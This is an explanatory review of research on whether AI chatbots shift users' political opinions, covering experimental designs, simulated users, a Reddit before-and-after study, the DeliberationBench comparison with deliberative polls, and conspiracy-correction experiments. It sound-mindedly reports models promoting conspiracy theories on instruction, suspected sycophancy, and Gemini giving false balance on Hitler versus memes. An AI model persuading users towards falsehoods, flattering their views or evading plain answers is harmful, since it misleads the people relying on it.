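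Researchers can also learn from the spread of users' views, but they need to compare it with the same control group they use for the average. Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of views rose by about 0.1 points after the policy conversations, a clear increase from the same people's earlier answers. When they compared this increase with the change in the travel group, the p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for significance. This result is a reason to look for polarization in a larger study, but it doesn't establish that the models caused any.

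Participants may also guess what the study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who discusses the minimum wage with a chatbot and then sees the same question again can easily work out the purpose. Having the control group chat about travel doesn't remove this problem, because that group has much less to guess from. Researchers can ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was for, or put the final questions in an apparently unrelated survey. If the shift is much smaller in the separate survey, or appears mostly among people who guessed correctly, some of it probably isn't a real change of mind.

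Hewitt and colleagues, like many teams, recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people complete studies for pay. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair among those people, but they may read more carefully than someone quickly checking a fact, and they didn't choose the subject. Matching the panel to the population by age and sex doesn't fix either difference. It helps to check whether the shift in views is similar among participants who already ask chatbots about politics.

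Paid participants may also have a chatbot write their messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* disabled copying and pasting for this reason. Messages that arrive implausibly fast or sound like an assistant are a warning sign.

A ten-minute conversation is a poor substitute for months of use. Suppose someone discusses the minimum wage once a month, each conversation moves them three points, and a third of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. Just after a conversation, the total would level off at:

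3 / (1 − 1/3) = 4.5 points

Later conversations may change a user's views less than the first one because the arguments are no longer new, or more because the user has come to trust the assistant. Finding out which requires a longer experiment, such as one that randomly assigns people to use an assistant for several months and surveys them repeatedly.

By then, the company may have changed the model. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between their six models' effects, which might suggest that results carry over from one model to another, but models could still differ a good deal on a single topic. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so a simple comparison of two models on one topic would reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.6 or more. Adjusting for earlier views would lower that to 0.36 if they correlate with later views at *r*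 = 0.8. A team should save the transcripts and rerun at least part of the experiment when the model changes.

### Simulated users

Recruiting thousands of people for every release is expensive, so some researchers replace them with language models instructed to play people with particular views. John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, did this in 2026. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, he had chatbots discuss 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, with simulated users. Half of these users had personas based on real Americans' beliefs, and the other half gave no background.

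In Burn-Murdoch's results, Grok pushed users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed them towards the centre-left. On average, hardliners on both sides moved towards the middle, even when the chatbots had information about their leanings. Burn-Murdoch suggested that AI might have the opposite effect on politics from social media.

UnHerd published a critical opinion piece that describes how he calculated the movement. By its account, each user's final view was a weighted average:

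final view = 0.8 × user's starting view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

If that is right, the moderation mostly follows from the formula, in which every user moves a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's answer. With that answer at 55 on a 100-point scale, a user who starts at 10 finishes at 19, and one who starts at 90 finishes at 83.

So the analysis measured the political position of the chatbots' answers but assumed their effect on users. Burn-Murdoch's result is still some evidence about the content of the answers. It suggests that the chatbots didn't simply echo each user, since that would have produced no movement. UnHerd adds that the study he cited to support the weighting tested chatbots instructed to persuade, so a weight of one fifth may well be too high for default answers.

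A better simulation would let the simulated users update their own views, and some evidence supports this approach. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average effects in a large set of US survey experiments. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in its training data. Correlations were low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups, and a neutrality test often depends on a difference of this kind, between parties.

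A high correlation also shows only that a model's predictions tend to be higher for larger effects. The model could overstate every effect and still reach a correlation of 0.85, but a neutrality test has to distinguish a small shift from none.

According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers usually validate simulations by comparing them with human data on the direction of effects, their size, or the distribution of answers. How well a simulation matches the answers is a poor guide to how well it matches the effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a 62-country experiment on climate messages. Their three models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by 8.7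 to 9.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.

The errors were largest for behaviour and smaller for beliefs and policy support, so the 9-point figure probably overstates the error for opinions. The models were also small and fairly old. Still, a method with errors anywhere near that size can't show whether an answer shifts opinion by three points. When Li and Ji gave the models examples from similar respondents, the simulated individuals' answers became more accurate, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

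Newer models have problems directly relevant to moderation. Pohl and colleagues used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to simulate each of 391 British participants, and matched each simulation with the real person. The participants had read Reddit comments on three topics, including a universal basic income. When the models were given people's real starting views, five of the six showed no systematic lean overall, although errors on different topics partly cancelled out.

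But the models generally placed too many people at neutral. Their simulated users also changed their views more often than the humans did, but by smaller amounts. Chatbots could therefore appear to moderate users' views in a simulation only because the simulated users drift towards the middle. All six models failed when they were not given the real starting views.

Simulated users may also miss the effect of new arguments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people publicly acknowledge replies that changed their view. They showed eight models 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and asked whether each reply would change the poster's mind. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People were more persuaded by replies whose wording differed from the original post,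 which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of new content, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. If a balanced answer shifts readers because one side's case is new to them, a simulation could miss the shift or show the opposite one.

Moore and colleagues found that changing the simulated user also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders. Their own simulated user, which explicitly tracks its beliefs, scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for ordinary simulated users. However, another language model assigned these scores, so they are weaker validation than they seem.

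Simulated users are useful for trying out questions and finding issues that deserve a human experiment. They can't yet support a claim that an assistant is neutral. That would require showing, on other issues, that they reproduce the small shifts that default answers cause in people.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Observational data cost much less than an experiment and cover real behaviour over months. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The researchers compared the three months before that date with the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

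estimated effect = (change across November 30, 2022) − (change across November 30, 2021)

This design, called difference-in-differences, removes patterns that repeat each year. To measure slant, Wang and colleagues checked which phrases in each comment were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in the 2021 record of Congress. Scores ran from −1 for liberal to +1 for conservative.

After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors each moved about 0.003 toward their own side. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Such a small shift can have that effect if most comments score very close to zero. Comments also became slightly less toxic and hostile. The growing divide came mainly from less active authors, whose writing showed more signs of AI assistance.

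The slant scores correlate positively, though modestly, with seven machine-learning measures, which gives them some validation. The method for identifying AI-assisted comments looks much weaker. Its detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. The main before-and-after comparison doesn't use this detector, but Wang and colleagues rely on it for their explanation, which is that AI-assisted replies echo the post they answer.

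They also caution that text shows what people expressed, which may differ from what they believed. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a sharper comment may hold the same view as before. Even a perfect study of this kind would therefore measure something different from an experiment on people who read an assistant's answers.

The way the researchers labelled authors creates a further problem. They classified them as liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and December 1, 2021, which includes the whole autumn of the comparison year. Suppose someone with no real lean happens to use a few liberal phrases that autumn and is labelled liberal. That winter, their average returns to about zero, so "liberals" seem to move right in the comparison year. A year later, neither season overlaps with the labelling period, so this movement doesn't occur. Subtracting the comparison year's change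 from the later year's change then makes liberals appear to move left after ChatGPT's release, and conservatives appear to move right.

This would also affect less active authors most, because an average of a few comments is noisier. Wang and colleagues found this pattern, and their checks with false release dates don't clearly rule out this explanation. Relabelling the authors using only their comments from June to August 2021, before either comparison period began, would show how much of the effect remains.

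## Comparing the shift with what public deliberation produces

Whether a three-point shift towards a higher minimum wage is too large depends partly on how much people's views would shift if they learned about the subject in a fairer way. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, uses the deliberative poll as that fairer way.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it properly. Between the opening and closing surveys, participants read the briefing materials, discuss policy proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them, and question experts with competing views.

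Stanford University's *America in One Room* describes a 2019 poll that brought 523 registered voters together for a long weekend. Democrats and Republicans each became less supportive of a proposal that was popular in their own party. Support for enrolling everyone in a more generous version of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, fell from 48% to 40%, mostly because of a drop among Democrats. Support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, fell from 35% to 25%, mostly because of a drop among Republicans.

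The main attraction of this standard is that people can accept it without agreeing on where opinion should go. A supporter and an opponent of a higher minimum wage will probably never agree on which way an assistant should move its users' views. But they might agree that reading balanced materials, arguing with people on the other side and questioning experts is a fair way to reach a view. Hewitt and colleagues add that participants in these polls learn facts, and that they change their minds mainly because they come across reasons they accept.

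In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the same three researchers (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) state the standard more directly. They say an AI system's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll on the same topic would have had on that user. This standard allows lopsided effects. If deliberation moves opponents of a wage rise by eight points and supporters by two, an assistant that does the same meets the standard, although it fails the tests of zero net shift and equal convergence.

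This comparison depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people will go on accepting the process after they have seen which way it moves opinion, but a party that loses ground in poll after poll may well stop accepting it. The second is that the changes in the polls come mainly from information, reflection and discussion. Kroner Dale and colleagues call this second assumption reasonable, and it may be, but their experiment doesn't test it.

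### The experiment and its main result

The benchmark draws on four polls run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with 2,460 American participants in total.

| Poll | US participants | Proposals | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | 9 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy, 2021 | 962 | 12 | Fossil fuels and alternatives to them |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform, 2022 | 582 | 8 | Ranked-choice voting and rules for casting a vote |
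| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | 36 | Rules for AI chatbots |

The 65 proposals range from paying every adult $1,000 a month to letting users have romantic relationships with chatbots. More than half are about chatbots, a subject few people would think of when they worry about political neutrality.

In the new experiment, each of the 4,088 participants was randomly assigned to one of 12 topics and one of the six models, and rated only the proposals on their own topic. The control group also rated these proposals but talked about travel instead of policy. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had one said it changed their views.

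Each proposal then gives a pair of numbers. Suppose a poll's participants move from 5.0 to 5.6 on raising the minimum wage, and people who discuss it with an assistant move from 5.0 to 5.3. The pair is (0.6, 0.3). With many pairs, researchers can check whether the proposals that gained most support in the polls also gained most in the AI conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues found that users' views tended to shift as they do in public deliberation. The association was statistically significant for the 29 proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and for the 36 on chatbots (p = 0.01). It also held among groups defined by party and by initial attitude. In the travel group, the association was not significant for either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

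These p-values show that the association is unlikely to be luck, but not how strong it is. Hewitt and colleagues plot the correlation coefficients but don't state them in the text. If the proposals were independent, p = 0.02 across 29 proposals would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.43, and p = 0.01 across 36 to roughly 0.42. Proposals on the same topic probably move together, so the actual coefficients could be quite different. At 0.43, differences between the polls' shifts would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the AI shifts (0.43² = 0.18).

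Hewitt and colleagues point out that noise in both sets of shifts makes the association look weaker than it is. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the poll shifts × reliability of the AI shifts)

Reliability is the share of the variation between proposals that isn't noise. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.42. Recruiting more people therefore raises a model's expected score even if the model doesn't change, so comparing two models on this benchmark requires samples of similar size.

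Noise also complicates the comparison with the travel group. About 255 people discussed each topic with a model, while only about 85 per topic talked about travel instead, so the travel group's averages are noisier and would correlate less with the polls anyway. A significant correlation in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. It would be better to subtract the travel group's change on each proposal, then correlate the net shifts with the polls.

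Kroner Dale and colleagues find it encouraging that the six models had such similar effects, but this is encouraging only if the shared influence is good. Participants noticed differences between the models and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the conversation was.

### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation measures whether two sets of shifts rise and fall together. It doesn't depend on the size of the shifts or on whether the two sets go in the same direction, as three invented assistants illustrate.

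| Proposal | Poll | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Tax large fortunes | +0.5 | +0.25 | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Expand tax credits for low-paid workers | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.8 | 0.0 |

The shifts produced by all three assistants have a correlation of 1 with the shifts in the deliberative poll. Assistant A moves people in the same direction as deliberation did and half as far, which is about the best one could hope for from a ten-minute conversation. Assistant B moves them one point further left than deliberation did on every proposal, and Assistant C moves them in the opposite direction from deliberation on two of the three proposals.

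Kroner Dale and colleagues write that people's views tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this. A reader would also need the direction and size of the shifts for each proposal.

This matters most for detecting a political lean. All 12 climate and energy proposals call for cutting emissions from fossil fuels or expanding some alternative. If an assistant added half a point of support to each of them, its correlation with the polls on those proposals would not change. A lean would be easier to see across the whole set, since some proposals, such as a lower corporate tax rate or compulsory photo identification for voters, appeal more to the right. But the lean could then raise or lower the correlation, depending on which way the polls had moved.

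A test of neutrality should therefore score the shifts on all proposals so that a positive number always means movement toward the same political side. It should then subtract the poll's shift from the assistant's net shift on each proposal, and report the average difference along with the correlation. An average difference near zero would be much better evidence of neutrality by this standard than a high correlation.

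### Where the conversations and the polls part ways

The results for the spread of opinion are less reassuring. The standard deviation of participants' views fell by 0.13 points in the original polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but did not change significantly in the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

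Comparing the rise in the spread with that in the travel group gave the p-value of 0.07 mentioned earlier. If discussing policy had widened the spread no more than chatting about travel did, chance would produce a difference this large about seven times in a hundred. The 95% range for the difference runs from just below zero to about twice the estimate. The data are therefore compatible with no widening and with twice the measured amount, but barely compatible with a narrowing. The conversations appear not to have narrowed the spread as the polls did, and they may have widened it.

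The result is similar for the gap between the parties. A change of +0.03 with p = 0.71 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.13 to 0.19, which excludes the polls' narrowing of 0.31. The polls' figure is uncertain too, with a range of about −0.57 to −0.05. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.03, though the analysis of the party gap was the unplanned one.

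An assistant that leaves the partisan gap unchanged meets the standard of not widening it. It falls short of the standard set by deliberative polls, because it shifts average opinion somewhat as deliberation does but doesn't bring the parties closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains this but haven't confirmed it. Two simpler explanations are that the conversation didn't include a fellow citizen who disagreed, and that it lasted ten minutes instead of a weekend. Researchers could tell these two apart by having some people discuss the same proposals for ten minutes with a person from the other party.

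It also isn't clear that deliberation regularly narrows the spread of views. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls, and finds that group members' views don't routinely or strongly converge, though there is a faint tendency in that direction. This doesn't contradict the figures above, which describe whole samples rather than small groups. But an assistant that doesn't narrow the spread may differ more from the four polls above than from deliberation in general.

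The average and the spread can also both match while the underlying process is quite different. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom, which they call opinion mixing. They use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which compares the order of every pair of people before and after. Without ties, the formula is:

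τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose four people start at 2, 4, 6 and 8. In one case they all move up a point, to 3, 5, 7 and 9. Every pair keeps its order, so τ = 1. In another case they finish, in the same sequence, at 5, 3, 9 and 7. The average and the spread are exactly as before, but two of the six pairs have swapped places:

τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

In the first case something moved everyone in the same direction together, while in the second people seem to have reconsidered individually. Goyal and colleagues found this kind of reshuffling in two large Meta Community Forum polls, with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. They also had comparison groups who only answered the surveys, which are essential because random survey noise also makes people swap places. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether AI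 conversations reshuffle opinions or mostly shift them in parallel.

### Whether the polls deserve to be the standard

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts choose what goes into the briefing materials and that nobody can make this choice from a "view from nowhere". If the materials on the minimum wage leave out a good study of job losses, the poll will record too large a shift towards raising the wage, and an assistant that makes the same omission will look neutral. Anyone relying on the results for the 36 chatbot proposals should find out what part Meta played in preparing the materials, since Meta also makes Llama, one of the six models tested.

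Critics also worry about the discussions. Men, white people and people of higher social class tend to speak more, so a group may drift towards their views regardless of how good the arguments are. *Deliberative Distortions?* calls this domination and reports no routine or strong movement towards the views of the socially advantaged. This is considerable evidence that such drift is not the general rule, though it could still have happened in a particular group on a particular issue.

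Even the method's defenders treat its quality as an open question. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and colleagues write that the claim that conditions are good "must be continually interrogated", and they cite experiments that separate the effects of the method's parts. These experiments matter for the benchmark. If most of the opinion change came from reading the materials, the polls would be a good standard for an assistant that informs people, but if it came mostly from wanting to get along with the group, it is hard to see why an assistant should reproduce it.

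The polls' results might also have been different with other participants. Kroner Dale and colleagues say they have to assume that another random sample wouldn't have changed its mind in dramatically different ways. The number of participants overstates how safe this assumption is, because people in the same discussion group influence one another. A common correction divides the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of the groups and ρ measures how alike the changes within a group are. With groups of 13 and a modest ρ of 0.05:

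523 / (1 + 12 × 0.05) = 327

The 2019 poll would then be about as informative as a poll of 327 people who had made up their minds separately. This correction accounts only for chance in who took part. Because everyone in a poll works from the same briefing, a larger sample can't show how much the result depends on it, but a second poll with materials by different writers could.

The four polls date from 2019 to 2023 and become less useful for comparison as they age. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant information had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon. Until then, an assistant may depart from an old poll because it has more recent information. Leaving out the issues that change fastest also removes some that people are most likely to ask about during an election.

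All the data come from Americans, and Hewitt and colleagues note that deliberative polling is rooted in Western liberal democracy, whose idea of desirable influence other traditions may not share. A first extension to other countries looks feasible for the chatbot proposals, because the data that Goyal and colleagues used from the 2023 Meta forum cover 1,529 participants, only 393 of whom were American.

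### Why a match shouldn't become a target

An assistant can move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by presenting only one side of the case, or by using a faulty argument whose conclusion happens to be popular with well-informed citizens. Kroner Dale and colleagues raise this possibility, and they want developers to use the benchmark together with tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

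Conversely, an assistant could inform people better than the poll did, and so perhaps move them the other way. Hewitt and colleagues agree that penalising the model for this would be wrong. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time and being especially suspicious of any that would benefit the company that made the model.

For these reasons they reject the benchmark as a training target and don't claim that a correlation of 1 would be ideal. The objection to training for zero effect also applies to training for the 0.6 points that a poll happened to produce. Since the proposals are public, a developer could also raise its score on only the benchmark's 65 questions.

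Kroner Dale and colleagues instead treat a correlation of zero, or especially a negative one, as a cause for concern. This use is more modest and easier to defend than the one the paper's abstract suggests, where a positive association is a sign that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects". If an assistant moved people against the polls on issue after issue, that would need explaining, but an assistant that moved them the same way as the polls might still be favoring one side, withholding arguments or pushing too hard.

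The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. There seems to be no published replication, and no sign that a developer has adopted the benchmark. Kroner Dale and colleagues hope it will become a regular part of model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. They plan to run simulated users on each release and bring in people only when the simulation produces an unusual result. The weakness is that nobody would follow up a shift the simulation missed. Also running the human experiment on a few randomly chosen releases would show how often the simulation misses one.

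The evidence so far is against replacing the polls in the same way, by having AI agents play the citizens and deliberate about current issues. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the agents started with much less varied views. The underlying study, *Can LLMs deliberate?*, gives them a diversity score of 6.5, compared with 18.8 for human groups. The agents' views then moved further apart during the discussion, while the human participants' views moved closer together.

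These agents were talking to one another, so the result isn't evidence about how an assistant affects its users. But it does mean that a simulated poll could be wrong about whether the spread of views grows or shrinks, which is how the AI conversations differed from the real polls. For now, keeping the reference source current means paying for new polls with real participants.

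## When an accurate answer moves one side more than the other

People learn facts when they take part in deliberative polls or ask an assistant questions. If one side starts with more false beliefs, learning the facts can shift that side's views more.

Suppose a bill would raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour, but 40% of its opponents and 10% of its supporters believe a rumour that the figure is $25. An assistant tells everyone the right figure, and half of those who believed the rumour accept the correction. Each of them becomes 10 points more favourable to the bill on the 100-point scale, because $15 sounds more affordable.

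opponents' shift = 0.40 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 points

supporters' shift = 0.10 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 points

With groups of equal size, the net shift is 1.25 points towards the bill. The assistant only stated a true figure, yet its answer fails the standards of zero net shift and equal convergence. The groups end up 1.5 points closer, so the answer passes the no-wider-gap standard, but only by chance. If the rumour had convinced 40% of supporters and 10% of opponents, the same correction would have pushed the groups 1.5 points further apart.

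An accurate answer can produce a net shift of zero if errors on the two sides offset each other, or if the false belief didn't affect anyone's opinion of the policy. Otherwise, the assistant can reach zero only by leaving the rumour uncorrected or by adding something that pushes against the bill, whether or not the evidence justifies it. An accurate answer meets the reference standard more easily, since an encyclopedia article with the right figure would probably move its readers in much the same way.

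### What AI correction achieves

In 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* that short conversations with a language model substantially and durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The model could draw on years of published evidence against well-known theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correction also works when little is known.

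Researchers ran one experiment with 472 Americans within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 Americans about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked to a model instructed to reduce their belief, some read a fixed list of the known facts, and a control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

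On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversations lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, relative to the control group. They lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did.

Republicans started with stronger conspiracy beliefs, but Costello and colleagues found no reliable difference between the parties in how far the conversations moved people. The experiments included only people who already suspected a conspiracy, so the same correction might not affect the parties evenly across the wider public. Suppose 30% of one party and 15% of the other believe a theory, and a conversation lowers the rating of every believer in either party by 7 points. The first party's average rating would fall by 2.1 points and the second's by 1.05.

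The choice of theories to test also matters. A survey that Costello and colleagues cite found that, within a week of the assassination attempt on Trump, 11% of Americans believed that someone had staged it and 12% that Democratic operatives had planned it. The first theory probably appealed more to Trump's opponents and the second to his supporters. If so, the effects of correcting both would largely cancel out, but an evaluator who tested only one would see a political lean.

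Related experiments suggest that the basic result is robust. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a reduction even when people thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* extends the finding to health and to another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.

But models can also strengthen false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue either for or against it. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of these theories as false. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it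 argued for it. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

People also considered the two kinds of conversation to be about equally unbiased. So neither the size of a shift nor users' impression of fairness is a good guide to whether an assistant moved people towards the truth.

The results depended heavily on the model's instructions and training. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for one. Among four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when told to promote a theory. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

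All these models had instructions to change people's minds. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They asked 1,147 UK residents how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two randomly chosen topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again. The topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

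Research increased belief in the true statements relative to the false ones by 0.26 on a log-odds scale. The gain differed between chatbots and search by only 0.02, with a 95% range of −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and they present this result as support for no difference. But the range extends beyond these limits on both sides, so the data don't rule out a difference they would have considered meaningful. The best estimate is still that chatbots and search worked about equally well.

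Doing research also raised participants' agreement with progressive statements relative to conservative ones, by 0.23 on the same kind of scale, and the chatbots and search engines again differed by only about 0.02. The chatbots therefore fail the standard of zero net shift but come close to matching search engines, a reasonable reference source. Participants may have learned facts that favoured progressive positions, but the chatbots and the search results could also have shared a progressive slant.

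Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two experiments in the United States, on crime rates and vaccine safety. In both, people who used ChatGPT learned more than people without outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

### Even rules with uneven results

Social media companies have faced a similar conflict for years, because a rule against misinformation affects one party more if its supporters share more misinformation. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, Twitter suspended Trump's supporters at 4.4 times the rate for Biden's.

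People who used Trump hashtags had also shared four times more links to low-quality outlets, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences*. Because the people judging the outlets might be biased, Mosleh and colleagues used ratings from eight professional fact-checkers and from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Both sets of ratings gave this result. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *More Evidence that Conservatives Are Not Unfairly Censored on Social Media* notes that the difference remained when only Republicans did the rating.

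This shows that a neutral policy could have produced uneven suspensions, but not that Twitter's policy was neutral. The ratings covered whole news sites, not individual stories. The researchers also estimated that pro-Trump accounts were more likely to be bots, which is another possible reason for suspending them.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied individual posts using Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write notes on posts they consider misleading. X displays a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of the 19,569 notes that met this condition between January 2023 and June 2024, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats.

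This ratio has two parts. Users proposed 1.50 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic ones, and 10.41% of the notes on Republican posts earned a helpful rating, compared with 6.78% on Democratic posts:

1.50 × (10.41 / 6.78) = 2.3

The larger number of notes on Republican posts could reflect who chooses to write notes. But if Democrats were flagging Republicans unfairly, notes on Republican posts should have won agreement from both sides less often than notes on Democratic posts, and they won it more often. Republicans didn't simply post more, either, since Renault and colleagues found more posts from Democrats in a random sample.

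These studies are about what people share, and people sometimes share claims they don't believe. The direction of the imbalance may also change with the subject. DiGiuseppe and Robison had GPT-4.1 correct several economic misconceptions, including one about tax cuts and another about rent control, which probably appeal to different parties. An evaluator therefore needs to measure who holds each false belief before predicting which side a correction will move.

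### When balance misleads

An assistant might try to avoid controversy by reporting that some people say the bill sets the wage at $15 and others say $25. This is *false balance*, presenting a settled question as if it were open. Experiments with news articles and expert opinions suggest that it weakens people's understanding of the established answer.

In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly assigned people to read different articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. People whose article presented both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism than people whose article gave only the case against a link. They were also more inclined to think experts were divided.

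In a study published in 2016, Derek Koehler showed people how many experts took each side of various questions. For some questions, he added comments from one expert on each side. The comments made people worse at distinguishing questions on which experts mostly agreed from those on which they were split, even though people could still see the numbers.

Neither experiment used an AI assistant, and a user who can ask follow-up questions might be harder to mislead in this way. But assistants sometimes produce false balance. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* notes that in February 2024, Google's Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes. Google quickly fixed the problem.

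False balance doesn't achieve effect neutrality either. In the example of the rumour, 60% of opponents and 90% of supporters have the right figure at the start. Suppose the "some say" answer makes a tenth of them switch to $25 and corrects nobody, and that each person who switches becomes 10 points less favourable to the bill:

opponents' shift = −0.60 × 0.1 × 10 = −0.6 points

supporters' shift = −0.90 × 0.1 × 10 = −0.9 points

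The net shift is 0.75 points against the bill. That is smaller than the 1.25-point shift from the correction, so a company that ranked answers by net shift alone would prefer the answer that left people worse informed.

### Accuracy, balance, and the line between facts and values

One response to the conflict is to put accuracy first and accept any resulting shift in users' views. *AI's Political Architecture* takes this approach for questions on which the evidence is overwhelming, and favors neutrality where the evidence is mixed or the answer depends on competing values. Users would often want accuracy put first too. Most of the people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information were checking things they had heard or read, so they were in effect asking to be told if those things were wrong.

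People who put balance first object that somebody has to decide which beliefs are false, and that the sides often disagree about which ones are. A developer who could label one side's beliefs as errors would have an excuse for almost any political lean.

The statements in the UK knowledge experiment show that this is a practical problem even for careful researchers. Luettgau and colleagues took their true statements from reports by reputable think tanks with varied political orientations. One statement they counted as true was that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy. Renewables supply about half of the country's electricity, but a much smaller share of its total energy, which also includes petrol and gas heating. A chatbot that explained the difference would have worsened its users' scores. The experiment also counted as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns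 had a minimal effect on death rates, although some researchers have claimed this.

Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives in the assassination attempt on Trump, so in conversations about it the model relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution and asking reflective questions. That was sensible, but telling someone a claim is unproven is a weaker correction than telling them it is false. An assistant that treats unproven claims as false will sometimes "correct" a belief that turns out to be true.

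A third approach is for the assistant to separate facts from values, stating the facts plainly and staying balanced on the values. Stray and colleagues chose the issues for their study of approval partly on this basis. For example, they asked whether people favoured carbon taxes, not whether climate change was occurring. On the minimum wage, the $15 in the bill is a fact, but whether higher pay is worth some risk to jobs depends on a person's values.

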